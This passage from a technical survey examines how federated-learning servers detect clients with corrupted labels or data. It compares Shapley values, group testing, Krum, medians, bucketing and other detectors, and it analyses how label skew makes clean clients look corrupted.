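Leave-one-out has a well-known weakness when clients can replace one another. Suppose there are three clean clients. A and B hold the same common classes, and only C holds the rare ones. The joint model scores 60 with A, B or both, 30 with C alone, and 90 with C and at least one of the others. Removing either A or B alone leaves the score at 90, so leave-one-out gives each of them a value of zero. If the server removed both, the score would fall to 30.

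The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, avoids this by considering every set of clients that a given client could join:

$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

The fraction is the chance that, if the clients join one at a time in random order, exactly the clients in $S$ come before client $i$. The Shapley value is therefore a client's average gain over all orders. With three clients there are six orders:

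| Order of joining | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| **Average** | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The same three clients therefore get quite different scores depending on the method:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model tested alone | 60 | 60 | 30 |
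| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Shapley value | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Testing each model alone ranks C last, leave-one-out ranks C first, and the Shapley value gives all three clients the same score. The Shapley value is the most sensible basis for exclusion here because all three clients are clean.

But the Shapley value depends on how scarce a client's data are as well as on how good they are. If ten clients instead of two held the common classes, each would get 60/10 = 6, and with 60 such clients each would get 1. A corrupted client that neither helped nor harmed the model would get 0. So the gap between a clean client and a useless one shrinks as more clients hold the same classes, until it is smaller than the random variation between training runs. Rewarding scarcity makes sense for dividing a payment, which is the Shapley value's purpose, but it makes the value a weak detector of corrupted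 clients.

All of these scores also depend on the validation set. The scores of 60 and 30 above assume that two thirds of the validation examples come from the common classes and that the model gets 90% of a class right once it has data for it. If the validation set contains no rare classes, the joint model scores 90 with A or B, 0 with C alone and 90 with all three. Leave-one-out then gives every client zero, and the Shapley values are 45, 45 and 0, so C looks useless. Learning extra classes may also make the model slightly less accurate on the common ones. If the score falls to 88 whenever C joins A or B, C's leave-one-out score is −2 and its Shapley value is about −1.3. A server that rejects clients with negative impact would then remove the only client with the rare classes, just as it would remove one with bad labels.

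### What the Shapley value costs

An exact calculation needs a joint model for every possible set of clients, or $2^n$ in all. That is 32 models for five clients, 1,024 for ten and more than $10^{30}$ for 100. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Data Valuation and Detections in Federated Learning*, describe several approximations for federated learning:

- MR stores the updates that clients send in each round and builds the model for each set of clients by combining stored updates, so that nobody has to train again. It does this round by round and takes a weighted sum. A variant called OR combines the updates of the whole run and scores the clients once.
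- TMC-Shapley samples random orders instead of going through all of them. Once the score of the clients who have already joined passes a threshold, it gives the remaining clients in that order zero.
- FedShapley divides each round's improvement among the clients that took part in that round.
- GTG-Shapley rebuilds models from stored updates, samples orders and stops early.

Stopping early is risky for clients with rare classes. If C's classes made up 1% of the validation set, C could add at most one percentage point of accuracy, and in the orders where C joined late, the calculation might stop before counting that gain.

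Li, Zhang and colleagues timed these methods on CIFAR-10 along with FedBary, their own alternative:

| Method | 5 clients | 10 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 31 min | 3 h 20 min |
| TMC-Shapley | 25 min | 2 h 30 min |
| MR | 5 min | 40 min |
| GTG-Shapley | 33 s | 7 min |
| FedBary (larger setting) | 2 min | 4 min |

The approximations were not always accurate. In one test, five clients had equal amounts of the same data, with 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of their labels wrong. Their exact Shapley values were close together, which suggests that wrong labels at these rates had little effect on the joint model. GTG-Shapley's scores were much further apart, with most between 2% and 38% of the total. When the clients had noisy pictures instead of wrong labels, some approximations reversed the order and gave the noisiest clients the highest scores, so a server that relied on them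 would have removed its best clients.

### Comparing data instead of models

FedBary scores clients without training a model. It compares each client's data with the validation set using the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least total movement needed to turn one set of examples into the other. The client and the server each measure the distance from their own data to an artificial dataset between the two, then add the results, so neither has to show its examples to the other. A client whose data lie close to the validation data gets a high score. The same calculation also scores single examples by whether giving them more weight would increase the distance.

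FedBary found every noisy picture when the calculation ran on the client's side and 76% when it ran on the server's, but it found only 45% of wrong labels. Li, Zhang and colleagues point out that a version with direct access to the raw data found just 47% of wrong labels, so the privacy protection was not the main problem. The distance hardly changed with the share of wrong labels, which they attribute to representing each label roughly, by the average and spread of the pictures with that label. Label skew also affects FedBary, because a clean client with rare classes will lie far from a validation set that has few examples of them.

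More recent work has moved the check to the clients and dropped the validation set. In *Fortifying Federated Learning Towards Trustworthiness via Auditable Data Valuation* (2025), each client runs its examples through its model and clusters the resulting lists of numbers. It sends the server the centre and spread of each cluster, with random noise added for privacy. The server combines these into a description of what typical data look like, and each client then discards examples that lie too far from it. Training with this method, called FAVD, took about 530 seconds, compared with 485 for ordinary training and 710 for FedBary.

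FAVD targets attackers who alter pictures slightly so that the model misclassifies them. The distance depends on the model's representation of the picture, not its label, so an unaltered photograph of a cat labelled "dog" would probably pass. The method might also reject a clean picture from a class that few clients hold. The threshold for "too far" therefore has to balance catching bad examples against keeping rare ones, as a threshold for clients does.

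### When the server sees only sums

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that most of these scores need. The server can still test the joint model after every round, and it usually knows who took part. Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, use this information to rank clients by the quality of their data.

One way would be to treat each round's improvement as the average quality of its participants and solve the resulting equations. Pejó and colleagues reject this because early rounds improve the model a great deal whoever takes part, and late rounds improve it very little. A good client that the server draws late would look worse than a poor one that it draws early. Correcting for this requires knowing how fast the model would normally improve, which itself depends on the clients' quality. Instead they compare neighbouring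 rounds, using three rules named after a 1966 western:

- The Good: if a round improves the model more than the previous round did, each of its participants gets +1.
- The Bad: if a round improves the model less than the next round does, each of its participants gets −1.
- The Ugly: if a round makes the model worse, each of its participants gets −1.

Here are five rounds with two of five clients in each, where only D is corrupted:

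| Round | Clients | Change in accuracy (points) | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | +10 | none |
| 2 | C, D | +4 | −1 each (the Bad) |
| 3 | A, E | +6 | +1 each (the Good) |
| 4 | B, D | −1 | −1 each (the Bad), −1 each (the Ugly) |
| 5 | A, C | +2 | +1 each (the Good) |

A ends with +2, E with +1, C with 0, B with −2 and D with −3. The rules correctly rank D last, but B is only one mark higher because it shared a bad round with D. More rounds should separate the two, as B will also train with other clients.

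Pejó and colleagues ran 100 rounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with two kinds of neural network. They randomised a different share of each client's labels, from all at the worst client to none at the best. In all 12 combinations of data, network and number of clients, the inferred ranking was better than a random one, but it got worse as the number of clients grew. Differences in client participation explain much of this decline. The last column below gives the gap between the honest clients' average score and the attacker's in a separate test, where all labels were correct and one client reversed its update.

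| Clients per round | Rounds per client (average) | Other clients in the same sum | Attacker's score below the honest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 40 | 1 | 23 to 27 |
| 5 of 25 | 20 | 4 | 4 to 19 |
| 10 of 100 | 10 | 9 | 1 to 5 |

With 100 clients, the server has only ten observations of each, and nine other clients affect each observation. In a round with ten thousand phones, as Bonawitz and colleagues describe, one phone's effect would be undetectable. A client with some wrong labels should also be harder to find than one that reverses its whole update.

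All of these splits were IID. Pejó and colleagues chose them because unequal splits would themselves create differences in quality. With label skew, a round's result would also depend on which classes its participants held. If the only clients with many frog images were absent from one round and present in the next, accuracy might fall and then recover, and the rules would mark down everyone in the first round.

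Pejó and colleagues also compared their ranking with leave-one-out scores, which need the separate updates. Leave-one-out did better, especially with more clients, but even with IID data it did not recover the true order perfectly. Their ranking still improved training. The server cannot weight clients individually under secure aggregation, but scaling each round's sum according to who took part gave smoother progress and higher final accuracy.

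They describe the whole method as a privacy leak, since a client may not want the server to know that its data are bad. Having every client take part in every round or hiding who took part would close the leak, but either measure would also stop the server from screening clients this way.

### Testing clients in groups

Quality Inference relies on whatever groups the server draws. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) chooses the groups deliberately, using an idea from group testing. In group testing, laboratories pool samples from several people and test the pools for a virus. If infections are rare, most pools test negative, and each negative result clears several people.

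Suppose clients 1, 2 and 4 form one group and clients 2, 3 and 5 another. Secure aggregation runs separately in each group, so the server sees two sums. If the first group's model is bad and the second's is good, then clients 2, 3 and 5 are clean, and client 1, client 4 or both are corrupted. If both models are bad, client 2 alone could be responsible, or one of clients 1 and 4 together with one of clients 3 and 5. Using more groups with more overlap narrows down which clients could be corrupted.

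Xhemrishi and colleagues put 15 clients into eight overlapping groups of four. The server scores each group's model on 100 clean examples, sorts the groups into clusters with similar models and scores, and passes only the groups in the best-scoring cluster. A decoding algorithm then works out which clients are most likely to be corrupted, allowing for a 5% chance that any single test is wrong. The server does this once, in the first or fifth round, and excludes the flagged clients for the rest of training.

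The method needs some groups with no corrupted clients. On average, about six of the eight groups are clean if one of the 15 clients is corrupted, about three if three are, and only about one if five are. If every group is contaminated, accurate tests would lead the server to flag every client. But the clustering test always passes the best cluster, so the server would clear some contaminated groups. The same would happen if every client had a moderate share of wrong labels.

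It also reduces privacy somewhat. The server can subtract one group's sum from another's, so badly chosen groups could expose a single client's update. If clients 1, 2 and 3 formed one group and clients 1 and 2 another, the difference would be client 3's update. Xhemrishi and colleagues choose groups for which every such combination still mixes at least four clients, so each client is hidden among four instead of 15.

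The experiments tested two ways of using the results to flag clients. One flags every client whose odds of being corrupted pass a threshold. The other estimates how many clients are corrupted and flags that many. On CIFAR-10, which was split evenly, corrupted clients labelled horses as deer. On ISIC2019, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, they labelled melanomas as moles. ISIC2019 was split among clients by camera system, so their class mixes and dataset sizes varied. Accuracy on ISIC2019 is averaged over classes so that rare diagnoses count as much as common ones.

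| Data, corrupted clients (of 15) | Result | No exclusion | FedGT, threshold | FedGT, estimated number | Exactly the corrupted clients excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0 | Accuracy | 81.7% | 81.2% | 81.5% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 | Horses called deer | 38.4% | 5.3% | 18.6% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 | Accuracy | 78.1% | 76.5% | 79.5% | 80.5% |
| ISIC2019, 0 | Melanomas called moles | 25.9% | 15.9% | 16.1% | 25.0% |
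| ISIC2019, 0 | Accuracy | 63.3% | 60.7% | 62.9% | 63.8% |
| ISIC2019, 5 | Melanomas called moles | 38.7% | 17.7% | 22.7% | 20.0% |
| ISIC2019, 5 | Accuracy | 60.3% | 54.9% | 61.4% | 61.0% |

On CIFAR-10 with five corrupted clients, the threshold version nearly eliminated the specific error, but overall accuracy was lower than with no exclusion. On the skin images, the threshold version lowered accuracy by 5.4 points because it removed too many clean clients. The estimated-number version, which flags fewer clients, did better on these images.

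FedGT flagged clients on ISIC2019 even when none were corrupted, and melanoma errors fell by about ten points. Xhemrishi and colleagues explain that some clean clients had such unusual data that they biased the model towards one diagnosis, so removing them helped with melanoma. This result comes from a single run, and accuracy differs by half a point between two columns that should be identical (no exclusion, and exclusion of nobody), so small differences in those rows mean little. In other runs, where corrupted clients shifted every label to the next class, the decoder sometimes removed the clients with ordinary data and kept those with unusual data.

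The melanoma and horse experiments also gave the server an advantage it might not have in practice, because it scored groups by their accuracy on the class under attack. Xhemrishi and colleagues suggest that a server could find that class by tracking each group's accuracy on every class. But a random validation set of 100 pictures may contain only one or two examples of a rare class, or none.

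## What do the updates themselves reveal?

A server without clean examples can still compare the updates with each other, or with what the same client sent before. Most methods of this kind come from research on "Byzantine" clients, which may send anything, whether through malice, hardware faults or bad data. Many of these methods are aggregation rules that replace the average with something a few odd updates cannot move far, and they don't produce a list of corrupted clients.

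### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Krum, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, gives each client a score:

$$s(i)=\sum_{i\to j}\lVert V_i-V_j\rVert^2$$

Here $V_i$ is the update of client $i$, and the sum runs over the $n-f-2$ updates closest to it, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ the number of corrupted clients that the server wants to withstand. The server adopts the update with the lowest score and ignores all the others. Take seven clients, a model with one parameter and f = 2, so that each score counts three neighbours:

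| Client | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | −2.0 | −2.1 |
| Score | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 18.62 | 19.86 |

Krum picks C. F and G are close to each other, but each of their scores also counts two distant neighbours. If the server had assumed four corrupted clients, each score would count only one neighbour, and all seven clients would tie at 0.01. Blanchard and colleagues therefore require 2f + 2 < n. If the server had assumed no corrupted clients, the scores of A to E would all count F, and Krum would pick A, the one nearest to F. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) studies this problem by treating the true number of corrupted clients and the server's estimate as separate quantities. Its bound on Krum's neighbour distances requires the estimate to be at least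 as high as the true number.

Krum's guarantee assumes that honest updates are independent draws from the same distribution and lie close together. With 20 clients, up to four of them corrupted, the formula of Blanchard and colleagues requires the typical distance between an honest update and the honest mean to be less than about a tenth of the length of that mean. They suggest that clients can meet this condition by using larger batches, which average out random variation, but larger batches do not remove the differences that arise when clients hold different classes, because those are not random.

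### One parameter at a time

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each parameter separately. The trimmed mean drops the k largest and k smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. For the seven clients above, with k = 2, the rules give:

| Rule | New value |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.30 |
| Krum | 1.20 |
| Median | 1.10 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.10 |
| Average of A to E only | 1.24 |

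If F and G have bad labels, the correct value is 1.24, and all three robust rules come close. But the server would receive the same seven numbers if F and G were clean clients and the only ones with certain classes. In that case the correct value is 0.30, which the plain average gives exactly, and the robust rules are off by at least 0.8.

Taking the median of each parameter separately can also discard what clean clients learned. Suppose three clean clients hold one class each, and each changes only the parameter that matters for its class, sending (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The average is a third in every position, but the median is (0, 0, 0), so the model learns nothing from any of them.

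### Clusters and the final layer

FLAME, a defence against attackers who plant hidden behaviours in a model, groups updates that point in similar directions and keeps only a cluster with more than half of the clients. It then shortens the longest remaining updates and adds random noise to the result. FLAME assumes that clean clients form one large cluster. Hospitals with different specialities may form several, and FLAME would then drop the smaller ones.

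LFighter, a defence against label flipping, uses only the updates to the network's final layer, where each class has its own set of weights. It finds the two classes whose weights changed most, splits the clients into two clusters by their changes to those weights, and treats the smaller and denser cluster as corrupted. The final layer is a sensible choice because the gradient of the standard training loss with respect to a class's score is the model's probability for that class, minus 1 if the class is the label. Training therefore raises the score of the labelled class and lowers the scores of the others.

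| Example | Model's probabilities | Signal for "cat" | Signal for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat labelled cat | cat 0.8, dog 0.1 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Cat labelled dog | cat 0.8, dog 0.1 | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Dog labelled dog | cat 0.3, dog 0.6 | +0.3 | −0.4 |

Training on a cat mislabelled as a dog raises the model's score for "dog" and lowers its score for "cat", but so does training on a correctly labelled dog. A clean client with many dogs and no cats can therefore look like a client that labels its cats as dogs. The weight updates still hold some evidence, because they also depend on the features of the picture, and a mislabelled cat links cat-like features to "dog". LFighter also relies on corrupted clients making the same mistake. Symmetric noise, which spreads wrong labels across all classes, should have a much weaker effect on the weights for any two classes.

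### A client's own history, and its first update

Comparing a client's updates with its own past updates seems to avoid the problem of skew, since a client with unusual classes is unusual in the same way every round. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its last one and the change in the global model since then. It flags clients whose actual updates differ from the predictions over several rounds.

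FLDetector did fairly well against flipped labels in a test in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025). On CIFAR-10, with 30% of clients corrupted, it classified 91% of clients correctly, compared with 70% for flagging nobody. This is surprising because a client that trains normally on the same wrong labels every round is also consistent, so FLDetector should miss it. Perhaps wrong labels make a client's updates harder to predict.

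MUD-HoG keeps two records for each client, covering its recent updates and all its updates so far. It is one of the few defences that separate malicious clients from unreliable ones, such as those with blurred pictures, and it treats the two groups differently when it combines updates. A long record, like ClipFL's repeated tests, averages out random variation but not the effect of a client's class mix.

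FedNS judges clients by the size of their gradients in the first round, and gives clients with damaged inputs less influence from then on. Acting early keeps bad data out of the model before it has done much harm. But label skew also changes the size of the first gradient. Suppose an untrained model gives each of ten classes a probability of 10%. Averaged over a client's data, the signal for a class is then 0.1 minus the class's share of the labels:

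| Client | Signals | Combined length |
|---|---|---|
| All ten classes equally, labels right | 0 for every class | 0 |
| All ten classes equally, half the labels wrong (symmetric) | 0 for every class | 0 |
| Two classes equally, labels right | −0.4 for two classes, +0.1 for eight | 0.63 |

In this part of the gradient, the clean client with two classes stands out and the client with wrong labels does not. The rest of the gradient also depends on the images, so damaged inputs can show up there, but a threshold on gradient size still has to allow for differences in class mix.

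### A limit on every rule

The seven-client example illustrates a general result by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. They first put a number on how much clean clients differ. Let $f_j$ be the loss on client $j$'s data, $f$ the average loss over the set $\mathcal{G}$ of clean clients, and $\nabla$ the gradient. The clients satisfy bounded heterogeneity if, for every model $x$,

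$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{G}}\lVert\nabla f_j(x)-\nabla f(x)\rVert^2\le\zeta^2$$

ζ is an upper bound on the typical distance between one clean client's gradient and the clean average. It is zero if all clean clients have the same data distribution, and it grows with label skew.

Now let a share δ of the clients be corrupted. For any training method, Karimireddy and colleagues construct clients for which the error is at least

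$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla f(x_{\text{out}})\rVert^2\ \ge\ \frac{\delta\zeta^2}{4}$$

where $x_{\text{out}}$ is the model that the method returns. The gradient is zero at the best model, so a floor on its size means that the method stops short of the best model.

The proof uses two situations that look alike to the server. Take $δ = 0.25$, $ζ = 1$ and a model with one parameter $x$. A quarter of the clients have the loss $x^2/2-2x$, which is lowest at $x = 2$, and the rest have $x^2/2$, which is lowest at $x = 0$.

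- If every client is clean, the average loss is $x^2/2-0.5x$, and the best model is x = 0.5.
- If the odd quarter is corrupted, the loss that matters is $x^2/2$, and the best model is x = 0.

The clients send the same updates in both situations, so any method returns the same model in both. The safest choice is 0.25, halfway between the two optimal models, where the squared gradient is 0.0625, or δζ²/4, in both situations. Any other choice does worse in one of them. In at least one situation, the loss is also at least δζ²/8μ above its minimum, where μ measures how sharply the loss curves. The paper prints 4μ instead of 8μ, apparently because of an arithmetic slip, but the bound grows with δ and ζ² in the same way.

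The result rules out any guarantee that a server can find the best model from the clients' updates alone. More rounds, more computing power or longer records of each client do not help, because the updates are identical in the two situations throughout training. The proof does not require a sophisticated attack, since its corrupted clients behave exactly like clients that train normally on different data, as a client with accidental label errors does.

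The limit is a worst case, so it does not predict the error on a particular dataset. It also does not rule out help from outside evidence. A server with representative clean examples could measure whether x = 2 or x = 0 predicts them better, so the validation methods can distinguish cases that these rules cannot.

Karimireddy and colleagues also consider models large enough to fit every clean client's data at once. The clean clients' gradients then all shrink to zero together, and a corrupted client becomes easier to spot late in training. They prove that training reaches the best result in this case if the clean clients' squared differences stay below B² times the squared length of the average gradient, with B² < 1/(60cδ). Here δ is the fraction of clients that are corrupted, and c is a constant that depends on the aggregation rule. With 20% of clients corrupted and c = 1, B has to be below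 0.29. The values of c that they prove for Krum and the medians are at least 16, which lowers the limit further. They found that larger networks reduced B², but the condition is strict for clients that share few classes.

### Failing with nobody corrupted

Karimireddy and colleagues also tested the standard rules with no corrupted clients. They made each digit in MNIST about half as common as the one before, sorted the examples by digit and cut them into equal pieces, one per client. About half of the clients would then hold only the most common digit, and about a quarter only the next.

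They compared Krum and the median with two other rules. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. Centred clipping starts from a guess at the average and limits how far any one update can move it. The last column shows the effect of bucketing, a remedy described below.

| Rule | IID | Skewed | Skewed, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
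| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 95.6% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

An accuracy of 80 or 90% is worse than it sounds because the test digits were as unevenly distributed as the training digits, and the three most common made up about seven eighths of them. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, the models had learned only the two or three most common digits. Centred clipping avoided this because it uses every update instead of choosing a typical one. It does need a limit on how far each update can pull the result, and that limit depends on how much clean clients differ.

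Dou and colleagues' results suggest a similar loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. With no corrupted clients, the trimmed mean reached 70% accuracy, while plain averaging reached 85%.

Krum can even select corrupted clients over clean ones. In another test by Karimireddy and colleagues, 18 of 20 clients were clean and held different digits, while the other two flipped their labels. Krum chose one of those two almost every time, probably because the clean clients had little in common with each other, while the corrupted clients both drew on the whole dataset and made the same errors.

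### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

Both remedies make the updates more alike before a standard rule sees them. Bucketing, the proposal of Karimireddy and colleagues, has three steps:

1. The server shuffles the updates.
2. It divides them into buckets of s updates and averages each bucket.
3. It applies Krum, the median or another rule to the bucket averages.

Averaging updates in buckets of two cuts the spread of the clean updates in half, measured as squared distance. But one corrupted update spoils its bucket. If three of 20 clients are corrupted, pairing all 20 gives ten buckets, and up to three of them are spoiled, so the corrupted share can rise from 15% to 30%. The proof for Krum only covers corrupted shares below a quarter after bucketing, so it applies to pairs only if fewer than one client in eight is corrupted. For the medians, the limit is one client in four.

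*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) replaces the random buckets with nearest-neighbour mixing. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a standard rule. With the seven clients above and f = 2, the five updates closest to any of A to E are A to E themselves, so all five become 1.24. F and G become −0.16. Krum or the median then returns 1.24, the exact average of the majority.

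Allouah and colleagues also offer a way to see why the standard rules fail when nobody is corrupted. They measure a rule by κ, the largest possible squared error in estimating the clean average, divided by the spread of the clean updates. For 17 clients, and leaving out constant factors, their formulas give:

| Rule | κ with f = 0 | κ with f = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1 | 1.44 |
| Median | 1 | 2.09 |
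| Trimmed mean | 0 | 0.64 |
| Lowest possible | 0 | 0.44 |

With f = 0, the trimmed mean trims nothing and equals the average. Krum and the median still pick out a typical update, and their error can be as large as the spread of the clean updates, which is large under label skew.

Mixing turns κ into at most 8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1), which falls to zero as f does. For f = 4 and n = 17 the multiplier is about 2.5, so the formula promises no improvement there. It can promise one only if fewer than one client in nine is corrupted. The case for mixing at higher shares therefore rests on experiments. In one, Allouah and colleagues used MNIST with 17 clients, four of which flipped their labels, and α = 0.1:

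| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 12.8% | 56.2% | 93.1% |
| Median | 33.3% | 70.2% | 93.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 36.9% | 70.2% | 94.8% |
| Geometric median | 93.9% | 96.2% | 94.2% |

Averaging with no corrupted clients reached 98.0% accuracy. Mixing fixed the three rules that had failed and made little difference to the geometric median, which had not failed. These figures are the highest accuracy reached during training, which favors unstable methods, and the comparison omits plain averaging with the flipped-label clients included. The results don't show how these rules handle milder, accidental label noise. Across the rules, the worst accuracy under five kinds of attack ranged from 70 to 79% with mixing and from 36 to 43% with bucketing.

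Neither remedy removes the lower limit on the error. If F and G are clean clients with rare classes, mixing returns 1.24 when the target is 0.30, and it pulls F and G towards the majority before the final rule is applied. Allouah and colleagues' guarantee contains a term proportional to f/n times the squared differences between clean clients, and this term does not shrink with longer training. Mixing and choosing the bucket size also require an estimate of how many clients are corrupted. Both remedies blend the updates, so the server can learn even less from the result about which clients have bad data.

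### How detection varies with skew

Dou and colleagues compared seven detectors with their own method, SafeFL, which creates a substitute for a validation set. For roughly the first 25 rounds, the server clusters the returned models, averages the largest cluster and stores the resulting global model. It then searches for 100 artificial examples that, when used for training, move the model along the same path as the stored models, and from then on it measures each client's loss on these examples. One version, SafeFL-ML, flags every client whose loss is above the median, and the other, SafeFL-CL, clusters the losses and keeps the largest cluster. Because the artificial examples are derived from averages of the largest clusters, SafeFL still assumes that clean clients resemble each other.

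The CIFAR-10 tests used 100 clients, 30 of them malicious. A parameter q controlled how skewed the clients' data was. Each example went with probability q to the group of clients assigned to its class, and otherwise to a random other group. With ten classes, q = 0.1 splits the data evenly and q = 0.9 makes it extremely skewed. The table shows the share of clients that FLDetector classified correctly. In the last column, each client held only three classes.

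| Attack | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.9 | Three classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates edited to lower accuracy | 89% | 87% | 96% | 98% | 100% | 92% |
| Hidden trigger, enlarged updates | 86% | 95% | 100% | 97% | 92% | 84% |
| Hidden trigger, split among clients | 82% | 85% | 89% | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Updates edited to suit the defence | 67% | 75% | 85% | 84% | 81% | 74% |

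FLDetector's accuracy clearly depends on how the data is split, but it is hard to tell whether more skew raises or lowers it. Dou and colleagues say the variation arises because skew makes a client's next update harder to predict. By their definition of q, however, accuracy mostly rises with skew. Elsewhere they call q = 0.1 extreme heterogeneity, which would fit the explanation but contradicts the definition. In the three-class test, which avoids this ambiguity, FLDetector did worse than at q = 0.5 under five of the six attacks they tried, and in two cases it barely beat the 70% that a server would get by flagging nobody. With no malicious clients, it still flagged about a third of them.

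SafeFL-CL classified 92 to 99% of clients correctly in the three-class test, the best result under every attack. But some of the published figures cannot be right as described. SafeFL-ML flags half of the clients in every round, so with 30 malicious clients among 100 it must flag at least 20 clean ones, and its accuracy cannot exceed 80%. Yet Dou and colleagues report 87 to 93% for it in the three-class test. Their false-positive and false-negative rates also match their accuracy figures only if the two labels are swapped. Until someone repeats the comparison, it is better evidence that detectors are sensitive to how the data are split than that any particular detector is best.

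## Why is an accuracy drop hard to blame on bad labels when clients' data differ?

ClipFL removed more clean clients when the data were skewed. Morafah and colleagues explain that validation accuracy can then drop because of either wrong labels or an unusual mix of data. Telling these causes apart depends on which accuracy the server uses. In ClipFL, the server tests each client's returned model on the server's own validation set. In the scheme of Rahman and colleagues, each client tests the joint model on its own data and reports the result. Label skew can lower both scores for a clean client, but for different reasons.

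### The client's model on the server's data

Suppose the validation set has equally many examples of each of $K$ classes, and let $A^j_k$ be the accuracy of client $j$'s returned model on class $k$. The client's score is the plain average

$$V_j=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}A^j_k$$

A clean client that holds only four of ten classes may return a model that gets the other six wrong. On a test set balanced across all ten, that model scores 40% if it gets every example of its four classes right, and 36% if it gets 90% of them right. A client that holds all ten classes but has a third of its labels wrong might return a model that is right 55% of the time on every class, and would look like the better client.

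A model that never trains on a class will not recognise it. *FedAvg for HAR* (2026), a study of human activity recognition, withheld one activity from each client's training data. The models that clients trained on their own scored zero on the missing activity. In federated learning, however, each client starts from the joint model, which can already recognise every class, so its model could in principle keep that ability during training.

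Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2023), in *Towards Fast and Stable Federated Learning*, measured how much of it survives. They split CIFAR-10 among ten clients with α = 0.1 and trained a small network for 50 rounds, in which each client made ten passes over its data per round. For every client and class they computed a forgetting degree,

$$\tau^j_k=\frac{A_k-A^j_k}{A_k}$$

where $A_k$ is the joint model's accuracy on class $k$ before the client trains. If the joint model gets 60% of frogs right and the client's model gets 3%, the forgetting degree is 0.95. A value of 1 means that the client's model has lost the class completely, and a negative value means that it has improved. For the classes that a client lacked, and for those of which it had only a few examples, the forgetting degree was always positive and close to 1. For its most common classes it was always negative.

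Chen and colleagues then took a client with nearly 5,000 examples and gradually deleted one of its common classes, which started with about 1,000. The client's model recognized the class until its share of the data fell to about 5%, then suddenly stopped recognizing it. Cutting a class of only ten examples to five and then to none made little difference. So a client may hold examples of all ten classes and still return a model that recognizes only three or four of them.

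*Preservation of the Global Knowledge by Not-True Distillation in Federated Learning* (2021) reports the same pattern at the same level of skew. The models that clients returned did well on data with their own client's class mix, but their accuracy fell sharply on test data weighted towards the classes that client had least of.

How much a model forgets also depends on how clients train. Chen and colleagues propose giving all clients one shared example of each class. During training, each client uses these examples, along with single examples of its own scarce classes, to keep its model's outputs close to the joint model's. This improved the joint model's accuracy. It would presumably also narrow the gap in validation scores between clean clients with few classes and clean clients with many, but they did not test it for screening.

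### The joint model on the client's data

The second score reverses the roles. Client $j$ has $n_j$ examples, of which $n_{jk}$ belong to class $k$. If the joint model gets each example of class $k$ right with probability $A_k$, the expected number of right answers is the sum of $n_{jk}A_k$ over the classes. Dividing by $n_j$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[a_j]=\sum_k \pi_{jk}A_k$$

where $\pi_{jk}=n_{jk}/n_j$ is the share of class $k$ in the client's data. In the first score every client has the same weights, $1/K$, and its own accuracies. Here every client has the same accuracies and its own weights.

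Rahman and colleagues state this formula for honest clients and compare it with the average client, whose class shares are $\bar\pi_k$. The difference is

$$\sum_k(\pi_{jk}-\bar\pi_k)A_k$$

which is negative when a client holds more than its share of hard classes. If the joint model were equally accurate on every class, the difference would be zero for any mix, because the shares of both clients add up to one. Skew therefore lowers this score only when the joint model is better at some classes than others. Skewed training tends to cause exactly that, since Chen and colleagues found that the joint model's accuracy on each class stayed steady with IID data and fluctuated widely with skewed data.

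Wrong labels have a separate effect. Suppose a share $q$ of the labels in every class is wrong, and let $C_k$ be the chance that the model, shown an example of class $k$, predicts the particular wrong label that the client has given it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[a_j]=(1-q)\sum_k\pi_{jk}A_k+q\sum_k\pi_{jk}C_k$$

with $\pi_{jk}$ now the share of examples truly of class $k$. Take a joint model that is right on 50% of cats and 90% of ships, and that takes a cat for a ship, or a ship for a cat, 5% of the time. Here are four clients that hold only cats and ships:

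| Client | Share of cats | Labels swapped | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | none | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.70 |
| B | 80% | none | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.58 |
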